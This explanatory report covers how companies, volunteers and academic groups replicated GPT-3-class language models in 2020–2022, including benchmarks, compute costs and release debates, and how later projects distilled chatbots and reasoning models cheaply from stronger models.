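| HellaSwag (best ending) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 64.0 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
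| SciQ (science questions) | 91.0 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Average of 16 language tests | 45.0 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 8.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 34.2 |

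GPT-J scored within three points of Curie on 15 of the 16 language tests. On the other, a small test of pronouns with wide margins of error, it scored 18 points lower. So about a year after OpenAI described GPT-3, volunteers with donated chips had roughly matched a version of it with a similar number of parameters, and anyone could download their model.

The full GPT-3 was still clearly better than GPT-NeoX, with a higher score on 14 of the 16 tests. GPT-NeoX's average was nearly four points lower, or 7% in relative terms, well outside Cottier's 2% margin. It scored higher only on a logic test, by too little to matter, and on a test of reasoning about physical objects, by three points.

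The size of the gap depended heavily on the task. On PIQA it was about one point, but on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts, it was 15. GPT-NeoX was also well behind on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from anatomy to US foreign policy, where it averaged about 29% and DaVinci about 33%. Guessing would get 25%, so GPT-NeoX beat chance by only about half as much as DaVinci did.

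Both of EleutherAI's models were far better at arithmetic than Curie, and GPT-NeoX even beat DaVinci at two-digit subtraction. Black and colleagues suspect that this is because the Pile contains so many equations. They cite research showing that GPT-J did better on sums whose numbers appeared more often in the Pile, and warn against concluding that the dataset makes models better at arithmetic in general. They could not explain why GPT-NeoX did so badly on HellaSwag, where it scored below a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model from Meta.

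A rough calculation suggests that the overall gap was due to the model's size rather than poor work. If GPT-3's average score rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, the scores of Curie and DaVinci imply that a 20-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have averaged about 48.5%, close to GPT-NeoX's 48.1%. A similar calculation based on training compute gives about 49.2%, so OpenAI may have used its compute slightly more efficiently. By either estimate, the volunteers were nearly as good at training language models as OpenAI had been in 2020. This was an improvement on Leahy's copy of GPT-2, which had failed despite having enough compute.

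This comparison leaves out GPT-3's best-known ability, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Black and colleagues tested their own models with five examples, but running the same tests on GPT-3 through the API would have cost too much. With the examples, GPT-NeoX's average score rose by 6.0 points, compared with 1.8 for Meta's 13-billion-parameter model. Its score on LAMBADA, however, fell from 72% to 70%, whereas examples had raised GPT-3's score in OpenAI's own tests. The prompt formats differed, so these results don't show whether examples would have narrowed or widened the gap.

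### Why the group stopped at 20 billion parameters

The volunteers blamed the hardware. According to EleutherAI's history, their software could handle a model with 175 billion parameters by July 2021, but a worldwide GPU shortage was delaying the chips. When it released GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI (2022) described a year of shipping delays, technical problems and dull debugging. The group's public training log, *GPT-NeoX 20B Pretraining*, dates from November 4, 2021, ten months after the agreement with CoreWeave.

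The shortage explains the delay, and the number of chips that finally arrived can explain the model's size. GPT-3 took about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-NeoX. At the speed the group achieved, training a full-size copy on 96 chips would have taken about 14 months. To finish in 76 days, as it did with GPT-NeoX, the group would have needed around 530 chips, and probably more in practice, since a larger model is harder to spread across a cluster. Sid Black, the lead developer, later told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that more GPUs would have been enough.

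Charles Foster, another member, gave a different reason in a comment on LessWrong, saying that many people in the group did not want to speed up the race to build more powerful models. This fits with the members' other interests. EleutherAI's history calls alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, one of the most important problems of our lifetime, and describes large models as a way to study it. It also says that an open GPT-3 was never the group's final ambition.

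But worry about a race doesn't explain the choice of 20 billion parameters very well. In January 2021 the group announced that it had the resources for a model of GPT-3's size, and in July it was still waiting for hardware to scale up. If many members already objected, they did not stop those plans. Foster's reason may better explain why the group didn't keep asking for more chips after February 2022. The group also had other work by then. Phang and colleagues describe projects on image generation, the inner workings of models, and training models with human feedback.

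I think a shortage of chips limited the size of GPT-NeoX, and the volunteers then stopped there because they lacked enthusiasm for going further. The difference matters to a forecaster because cheaper chips would remove the first obstacle, while the second depends on whether the people able to build such a model want to.

### Should they have released it?

Less than three years after withholding his GPT-2 copy, Leahy and his co-authors called the release of a much larger model their paper's most important contribution.

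Black and colleagues argued that researchers who study the harms and inner workings of language models need access to the weights, and that few of them worked at the companies that had them. Several earlier papers had depended on public models, including work on how models memorize their training data. The group also released partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX, saved every 1,000 steps, so that others could study how its abilities developed, while OpenAI's API gave no comparable access to partly trained models.

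They were more dismissive of the claim that public access would be dangerous, writing that the people who made it were happy to use large models themselves and objected only to others having them. They thought governments and companies able to train such models were far more likely than a random individual to cause large-scale harm.

I think this last argument is weak, because releasing a model gives more people access to it, which can add to the total harm even if companies are the greater danger. OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused GPT-3, but nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. This was a practical concern because GPT-NeoX needed only two high-end consumer graphics cards or one professional card to run. But anyone who just wanted the best text generator could already pay for GPT-3, so GPT-NeoX offered someone with bad intentions a weaker model without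 supervision.

Critics could also object that the release would speed up the development of more powerful AI. Black and colleagues acknowledged this risk but considered it small, because the most aggressive developers already had better models and GPT-NeoX was only the 13th largest of its type. They also believed that the most valuable knowledge was that scaling up works at all, which OpenAI had already made public.

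That argument is good for the weights but weaker for everything else the group released. AI21 Labs had no need for a 20-billion-parameter model, yet it used the Pile to train a model nearly nine times that size. The group also worked in public by default, and Phang and colleagues concede that it could not check every discussion for dangerous information as carefully as it checked a major release. Black and colleagues wrote that their argument depended on the circumstances of this release, and asked other developers to think carefully about what they published and when.

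## Who did match GPT-3, and what held everyone else back?

Large companies matched GPT-3 first. DeepMind did so with Gopher after seven months, and Meta after 23 months with OPT-175B, the first successful model declared to be a copy of GPT-3. Cottier found no comparable model built in those two years without the help of a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million. He concluded that the cost of computing power was the main obstacle for everyone else.

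Cottier based his conclusions on about 500 hours of research for Rethink Priorities, mostly between April and August 2022. He wrote case studies of nine models and interviewed or emailed about 30 people, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He gave a confidence level for most of his claims, but warned that many of his estimates span a factor of ten and that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition. He also called the project's database incomplete.

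### Which models reached GPT-3's level

Cottier writes of both nine and 13 "GPT-3-like" models because he counts different things. His *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) defines a GPT-3-like model as one that predicts text, uses all its weights for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. By September 2022 he had found 13, including GPT-3. Nine of the others came before OPT-175B and two after. His nine case studies are a different group, made up of seven GPT-3-like models and two models clearly weaker than GPT-3, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese model PanGu-α.

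To count as GPT-3-like, a model needs only a third of GPT-3's training compute, so it may still be worse than GPT-3. Cottier calls compute a flawed proxy for ability because a developer can waste any amount of it. The table gives his 2022 judgments on ten of the models.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training finished | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | better |
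| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | about May 2021 | perhaps equal, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | about June 2021 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | about July 2021 | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | about July 2021 | probably equal, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with a state-sponsored laboratory | 260 billion | about September 2021 | probably equal, in Chinese |
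| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | about November 2021 | much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open research project | 176 billion | July 2022 | similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI, China | 130 billion | by August 2022 | probably better |

The remaining two are DeepMind's Chinchilla, which beat Gopher with the same amount of compute, and Google's LaMDA-PT, which was probably worse than GPT-3.

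The evidence behind some of these judgments is thin. Cottier spent about half an hour searching for information on HyperCLOVA, and one database lists so little compute for it that it wouldn't count as GPT-3-like. He spent about two hours on GLM-130B. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one point on a broad exam, four points on LAMBADA and nine on a collection of varied tasks. Cottier suspected they had picked favorable tests.

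Only Meta and EleutherAI clearly set out to copy GPT-3. The other developers wanted higher scores, a model for another language, or a result new enough to publish. Their work is good evidence of who could have copied GPT-3, but most of them kept their weights private, so they gave outsiders little or no way to run such a model.

### How far behind was DeepMind?

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020 and published its paper a year later. Gopher beat the best earlier results, including GPT-3's, on 100 tasks, 81% of those DeepMind compared. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, told Cottier that DeepMind had started building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push." Irving said DeepMind withheld the weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm.

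The usual figure of seven months for DeepMind's lag behind OpenAI runs from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. If so, OpenAI had such a model 14 months before DeepMind did. Seven months is the better guide to how quickly a strong rival can respond to a publication, but 14 months is closer to how long OpenAI had the capability to itself.

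### How good was OPT-175B?

Meta said it wanted to replicate GPT-3. By Cottier's estimate, its team needed only 78 days from the start of the project to train the model, then took another four months to publish. About 17 of the 23 months therefore passed before Meta decided to start the project, even though it had the means to build the model.

Meta let anyone download smaller versions with up to 66 billion parameters. According to *OPT* (2022), the full model was available on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people could qualify for access, with a 90% interval of 200 to 3,000.

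Readers of Cottier's report objected to his counting OPT-175B as a successful replication based on its scores on 14 benchmarks. Several had heard from people who used OPT that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and one reported complaints that it was even worse than GPT-NeoX-20B. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He also wrote that if he had started the project then, he probably wouldn't have called OPT-175B a successful replication.

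These complaints are users' impressions, not the results of matched tests. OpenAI had also improved GPT-3 since 2020, so some users may have compared OPT with a better model than the one Meta was copying. Still, the complaints are a reason to doubt that 14 benchmark scores capture how useful a model is. If OPT-175B doesn't count as a replication, 23 months is only a minimum for the time it took to replicate GPT-3. The capability had still spread, since several companies had built better models of their own.

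### BLOOM, a mixture of volunteers, company and state

BLOOM is hard to classify as either a grassroots or a corporate model. BigScience, which built it, described itself as an open collaboration with no legal status, and hundreds of researchers from universities, companies and elsewhere took part. But Hugging Face, a company that had raised at least $40 million, started and led the project. Two French state research agencies, CNRS and GENCI, gave BigScience an estimated $3.4 million worth of computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer.

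Far fewer people trained the model than took part in the project. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, apparently the lead contributor to the model's development, told Cottier that a few dozen people had worked in the modeling group and probably three in the engineering group. Cottier thinks the project's openness helped it find skilled people, because anyone could contribute and the best contributors became known.

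BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 A100 chips for three and a half months, or about 40,000 chip-days, according to a talk on sam.onl (2026). That is 5.5 times what EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B, and about what EleutherAI would have needed for a full-size copy of GPT-3. Open collaboration could therefore produce a model of GPT-3's size once a government supplied the chips, though unlike EleutherAI, BigScience also had a company's engineers.

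GLM-130B came from a similar partnership in China. Researchers at Tsinghua University developed it, and the startup Zhipu.AI paid for all the training compute, which consisted of 96 servers with eight A100 chips each. The announcement said the weights were public, but in October 2022 Cottier found that people had to apply for them.

### What went wrong during training

Having enough chips doesn't guarantee a successful training run. Meta published its training code and the logbook its engineers kept during the OPT-175B project. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company wanted to make it easier for other researchers to build on the work, and to let them know how much compute and human effort the model had taken.

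The simplest problem was broken hardware. Training used 992 chips at once, and one failed machine could stop the whole job. According to *OPT*, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and software restarted it an estimated 70 more times. The team also had to replace more than 100 servers. If each held eight chips, the run used only 124 servers at a time. After a failure, training resumed from a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and any work done since then was lost.

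According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the logbook, the job was running 52–59% of the time. This fits Cottier's figure of 33 days of training over about two months. A small group renting a similar cluster would also have to pay for the idle time, unless its contract excluded it.

Unstable training was harder to fix, because engineers had to work out the cause. The loss, which should fall steadily, occasionally shot up. Meta kept the weights in a compact 16-bit format, in which very small adjustments round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplied the loss by a large factor before calculating the adjustments, and reduced the factor if the numbers became too big to store. One warning sign the engineers noticed was that this factor tended to collapse to zero when the loss shot up.

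The OPT-175B team sometimes changed the settings before restarting from a checkpoint. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, describes how the team decided that its first full-scale run had major problems and abandoned it for a new series of runs. Small trials had not prevented this. The lessons listed in an @Scale abstract for a talk about the model's development include hardware failures, numerical instability, and the limits of applying small-scale results to large models.

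Other teams had similar trouble. The website sam.onl lists frequent jumps in the loss for BLOOM and increasingly frequent ones for GLM-130B, some of which went away without intervention.

### What it cost

Cottier estimated that OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much to train as GPT-3. The ranges in brackets are his 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
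| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips explain most of the saving. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the A100, which has 2.5 times the maximum speed and cost about as much to rent in 2022. Meta also reported running its chips at 47% of their maximum speed, against 21% for GPT-3. Together these differences account for a factor of 5.6, although Cottier was unsure whether developers measure these percentages in the same way. The overall saving is also uncertain because the interval for GPT-3 is wide. Comparing the ends of the two ranges gives a saving of anywhere from about twofold to more than twentyfold.

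The totals for all compute depend on Cottier's guess that a whole project uses about three times as much compute as the final run, with a range of two to five. One researcher at a company told him that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much compute for preliminary work as for the final run. EleutherAI's whole project used only one and a half times as much as its final run, but Stella Biderman told Cottier that this was exceptional, because the group had already trained several smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky."

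The 2022 study estimated that total compute for an average project of this kind cost 16 times as much as labor, with an interval of 3 to 81, and 31 times as much as collecting the raw data. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that staff made up 29–49% of development costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, or 19–33% if equity is excluded. With equity included, hardware and energy cost only about one to two and a half times as much as staff. The newer study covers different models and, for chips, counts only the value they lose during use, so it doesn't directly refute the older ratio. But it makes the claim that labor was a minor cost look much weaker.

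Running a finished model was far cheaper than training one. Cottier estimated that someone could run BLOOM on rented chips for a day and generate 150 million words for $240. The same amount of text from OpenAI's API would have cost about $4,000. He thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run such a model themselves. He estimated that the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million, about a fifth of the cost of developing it, but noted in February 2023 that his view on that comparison had changed.

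### How much skill can replace money

The estimates for OPT-175B describe one strong team. To see what other groups would need, Cottier built a simple model in which skill and money partly replace each other. It starts with a project's total compute budget:

B = K × Q × C × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and C is the list price of one operation on a rented chip running at full speed. The other three terms depend on the team:

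- U is utilization, the share of the chips' maximum speed that the team achieves.
- K is the project's total compute divided by the compute in the final run. A team that makes fewer mistakes has a lower K.
- D is the price the team pays as a share of the list price. Cottier assumed 0.63 for a one-year rental contract on Google's cloud and 0.3 for a company that owns its chips.

He combined these three into a "talent factor":

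F = U / (K × D)

A higher F means that a team gets more useful training out of each dollar. Rearranging the first equation gives the F that a team needs on a given budget:

F = Q × C / B

For GPT-3, Q is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. At Google's 2022 list price for an A100, Q × C is about $820,000, which is what the run would cost if the chips always ran at full speed. A team with $1 million therefore needs an F of about 0.82, and a team with $10 million needs about 0.082.

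| Budget | F needed | Example of U, K and D | F achieved | Who could do it, according to Cottier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 0.5, 2, 0.3 | 0.83 | only top AI companies |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 0.4, 4, 0.35 | 0.29 | a startup with $10 million and four experienced engineers |
| $10 million | 0.082 | 0.3, 5, 0.63 | 0.095 | four people with two years of relevant experience between them |

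With a budget of $1 million, a team would have to run its own chips at 50% of their maximum speed and spend no more on all its experiments than on the final run. Cottier knew of only one team that had reached such a speed, the Google team that built PaLM. With $10 million, a team could rent chips, run them at 30% of their maximum speed and spend four times as much on preliminary work and failures as on the final run.

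Cottier was 70% confident in his broad conclusions from the model, allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the budgets and skill requirements. He admits that the model is crude, since utilization doesn't rise in proportion to experience and the formula leaves out how long the project takes. It also mixes skill with wealth, because a company that owns its chips has a lower D, and so a higher "talent factor," even if its engineers are no better than anyone else's.

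The model also doesn't work for volunteers with donated chips. EleutherAI could use only as many chips as CoreWeave had available. But because it paid nothing, its D was zero and its F infinite, which implies that it could have trained a language model of any size. For such groups, the number of chips and the length of the loan matter more than the price.

### What slowed the copies and what sped them up

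Cottier ranked compute as the main obstacle to developing GPT-3-like models and expertise as the second. The necessary expertise was mostly in engineering, such as splitting a model across hundreds of chips and finding faults during a training run. About 40% of the people on the teams he studied did this kind of work. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told him that universities struggled to hire such engineers because the work is far from what doctoral students are trained and rewarded to do.

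Missing data and software caused smaller delays. Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022) estimates that GPT-NeoX-20B would have appeared two months earlier (interval of one to six months) if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code. It attributes about four more weeks of delay (interval of one to ten weeks) to the lack of a suitable dataset and of code to prepare one. For OPT-175B, it puts the delay from missing code at only two weeks, since Meta had more engineers and more experience than EleutherAI. All these figures are educated guesses. The two-month estimate, for example, is based mainly on EleutherAI's volunteers having worked on their code for more than a year.

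Even if OpenAI had published both its code and its data, the volunteers might have saved only about three of the 20 months between GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX-20B. OpenAI did publish GPT-3's settings, such as the learning rate, and Cottier estimates that this saved anyone copying the model about 8% of their total compute. He puts the time saved on GPT-NeoX-20B at two weeks in *Publication decisions for large language models* but at one month in his summary for Rethink Priorities, so these numbers are rough.

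Publicity was the main factor that sped up development. OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without its usual blog post, and for about six weeks few people searched for the model on Google. Interest jumped in July 2020, when early users of the API posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, but his interval runs from one to 18 months, and he couldn't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the paper.

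Donated compute came second, since EleutherAI and BigScience depended on it. Free software for training large models, above all Megatron-LM, came third. Nvidia wrote Megatron-LM for its own GPT-2-style model and published it in 2019. A follow-up paper in 2021 explained how to combine several ways of splitting a model so that it could train on thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used the code.

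Cottier calls this process a *diffusion cascade*. A developer may keep its best model secret, but other people publish tools, datasets, smaller models and descriptions of their methods, and each of these makes the next attempt easier. He considered tools the most important, followed by published methods. Datasets mattered too. The volunteers who failed to copy GPT-3 at full size helped Meta, a much richer company, do so, because Meta trained OPT-175B partly on text from their dataset, the Pile. The cascade mostly helps developers who are behind. The leading companies already had their own software, and Cottier was 90% confident that code published long after a model would speed up their next releases by no more than a month.

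### Was compute really the main obstacle?

The best evidence for Cottier's ranking is that every successful team had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on compute. Matching GPT-3 required no major scientific discovery once its paper was out. The volunteers' lead developer thought a lack of chips had held them back.

But the effects of money and skill can't be separated in Cottier's sample. Of the two declared attempts to copy GPT-3, Meta's had plenty of chips and full-time professional engineers, while EleutherAI's had few chips and mostly part-time volunteers. Cottier was unsure whether EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had more chips. In one place he is 65% confident that it could have, but in another he says only that this was more than 20% likely.

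It is just as unclear what held PanGu-α back. Huawei and its partners gave it more parameters than GPT-3 but trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, which took a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier thought it about equally likely that they had run out of time, run out of money or met a technical problem they couldn't solve, so the cost of compute may not have been the obstacle.

A lack of compute clearly did not hold back the largest companies. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind had not realized how useful scaling up language models would be. Google could probably have afforded a model of GPT-3's size in 2020, but it took about 18 months to train a better one because it was paying less attention to scaling than DeepMind was. Meta's 17-month wait before starting OPT-175B also suggests that interest mattered more than cost.

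A lack of interest probably also explains why so few others tried. Cottier guessed that thousands of companies and most governments could have afforded such a model, but he found only about a dozen models like GPT-3. Some companies and governments must have lacked the engineers to build one, but many probably saw no reason to. A lack of enthusiasm also helps explain why EleutherAI didn't try again after GPT-NeoX-20B.

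Compute was probably the main obstacle for people who wanted to copy GPT-3 but had no rich employer or sponsor. Even so, Cottier's figures don't settle how much money a skilled team could have saved, because his estimate of the budget that four moderately experienced people would need ranges from $3 million to $30 million. For people who did have a rich employer or sponsor, the delay depended more on when somebody with enough chips decided that such a model was worth building. Outsiders' access then depended on whether that developer was willing to give the model away.

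## Can a small group catch up by training on a stronger model's outputs?

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 on a model that they judged about as good as text-davinci-003, an improved version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API. By Cottier's estimate, Meta had spent about $6 million on compute for its own copy of GPT-3 a year earlier. The Stanford team avoided nearly all of that expense by training a weaker model on text-davinci-003's answers, a method called distillation. Small groups have since copied the style of chatbots and some specific skills for a few hundred dollars. But they start from a model that somebody else paid to pretrain, and that model's quality largely limits what they can achieve.

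### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe how they built the Stanford model:

1. They collected prompts. Starting with 175 instructions and answers written by people, they asked text-davinci-003 to write more instructions in the same style, and ended up with 52,000.
2. They recorded the teacher's answer to each instruction. Together with the first step, this cost less than $500 in API fees.
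3. They fine-tuned a base model on the instructions and answers. The base was LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Training took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

Fine-tuning on eight chips for three hours takes 24 chip-hours. Pretraining the same LLaMA model took 82,000 chip-hours, about 3,400 times as much, according to figures from the Vicuna Team (2023), who built a similar chatbot. Fine-tuning needs so little computing because the base model has already learned grammar, facts and some reasoning from about a trillion tokens of text. The 52,000 examples mostly need to teach it to follow instructions instead of just continuing the text. They would teach very little to a model with random weights.

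A company that distills its own model can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Outsiders have less information to train on because API customers usually see only the finished text, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

### The chatbots of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. The leak gave hobbyists a strong base model that they could not have trained themselves.

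Programmers quickly got LLaMA running on cheap hardware, as Willison recounts in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On March 11 one programmer reported running the smallest LLaMA model, compressed to four bits per weight, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It took ten seconds per token. Two days later somebody had it running on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and by the next day an older phone took one second per token.

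| Project | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Cost | Claimed quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003 | under $600 | 90 wins to 89 against its teacher |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT | about $300 for training | 92% of ChatGPT's score |
| Open Assistant | Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon, 12 to 40 billion parameters | 161,443 messages, mostly written by volunteers | unpaid work and donated chips | close to ChatGPT on some tests, far behind on others |

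Alpaca's five student authors scored it by comparing pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The tasks were everyday ones such as writing emails and social media posts. The near tie surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that their test was limited. They also found that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than the stronger model did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

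The Alpaca team later took down its public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters. It had allowed only academic use of the model, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Alpaca*, a commenter quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that people didn't realize what a big deal this cheap fine-tuning was.

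Vicuna followed on March 30. Its builders, mostly students at American universities, trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared on a website called ShareGPT, so they didn't have to buy answers from OpenAI. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate both models' answers to 80 questions out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, which gives the 92% in the table.

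The Vicuna Team called this test "fun and non-scientific," and their own results show why. GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers 638 points when it graded them alongside ChatGPT's, but 694 alongside plain LLaMA's, so the score depended on which model Vicuna was compared with. Plain LLaMA, which had no training as a chatbot, got 513 points, or 74% of Vicuna's score. Since a model without that training can score so high, Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's score may still leave a wide gap between them.

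Open Assistant relied on volunteers instead of a stronger model for its training data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers used a website to write both sides of conversations, rank the replies and flag spam. They wrote in 35 languages, though mostly in English and Spanish. A few very active people contributed a large share of the messages, and about 5% of the messages were synthetic.

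The models trained on these conversations did best in chat. One based on Falcon, an open-weight model with 40 billion parameters, scored 1192 to ChatGPT's 1110 in a ranking from the Vicuna project. But on HumanEval, a programming test, the best Open Assistant model in the comparison scored 20% and ChatGPT 72%. On seven language tests, the training raised Falcon's average by about two points, but the average for Pythia, a model from EleutherAI, slipped from 60.33 to 60.28, although Kilcher and colleagues say that models trained on their data consistently improved on the base models.

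Writing the data by hand therefore didn't remove the weakness in programming, but it freed the project from OpenAI's terms of use. The work took more than 625,000 small tasks, which volunteers did without pay.

### What the raters missed

Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether training open models to imitate ChatGPT could bring them level with it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. This broad collection combined about 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord.

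Seventy-one crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers left out programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

On standard benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, however, broad imitation did not improve the base model's scores and sometimes lowered them. The researchers also made a narrow dataset of about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The table gives the scores on that test.

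| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | 20 |
| broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) compared two ways of training LLaMA models on ChatGPT's outputs. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31. Training on ChatGPT-generated questions and answers similar to those in the test closed 64% of the gap to ChatGPT for the 13-billion-parameter model and 36% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations widened the gap for both. A small group could therefore copy one well-defined skill much more easily than the whole chatbot.

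The copies had learned ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the best-trained copy 81%, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked a second time. GPT-4 rated 98% of ChatGPT's answers and 98% of the copy's as authoritative in tone. But one of the copy's answers, about a machine learning method, was completely wrong despite having the same neat structure as ChatGPT's. Crowd workers without technical training could easily miss such mistakes.

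Gudibande and colleagues concluded that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. LLaMA was pretrained on several thousand times as many tokens as the largest imitation dataset contained. Using a larger base model improved the scores far more than adding imitation data did. They also warned that training a model to repeat facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

The study was limited to base models of up to 13 billion parameters and simple ways of choosing prompts. The researchers never used ChatGPT to grade a student model's own attempts, which might have worked better than copying. They thought that a developer whose base model was as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's behavior, so their skepticism applied mainly to copying across a large gap in ability.

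### Reasoning models for less than $500

Small groups soon had better base models, and in late 2024 they had a new kind of model to copy, OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI kept the details secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability, and described how it was trained.

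Three projects in early 2025 used distillation. They recorded a stronger model's *reasoning traces*, the working it writes before its answer, and fine-tuned a weaker model on them. These scores are the percentage of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 that each model solved. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong high school students.

| Model | Base model | Traces and teacher | Cost of final training | AIME before | AIME after |
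|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 from QwQ | about $450 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 from Gemini | under $50 | 26.7 | 56.7 |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 from R1 | no figure given | no figure given | 52.7 |

All three base models came from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had paid to pretrain them. Alibaba also made QwQ, the teacher for Sky-T1.

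NovaSky, a team at Berkeley, released *Sky-T1* about four months after o1-preview, the early version of o1. The team kept only traces that led to a correct answer and fine-tuned the base model on them for 19 hours on eight H100 chips. Sky-T1 solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, and o1-preview solved 12. A one-problem lead means very little, especially since the same base model solved five problems in NovaSky's test and eight in the s1 team's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Sky-T1 scored 57% and o1-preview 75%.

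In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used even less training, fine-tuning their model in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The price in Gizmodo's headline, *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50*, is for the cloud computing. But the team had first collected traces for 59,000 questions and used three other models to help find 1,000 that were hard and varied enough. The model scored 50% on AIME when trained on the selected traces, compared with 37% when trained on 1,000 chosen at random. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to 53% but took 394 chip-hours instead of seven.

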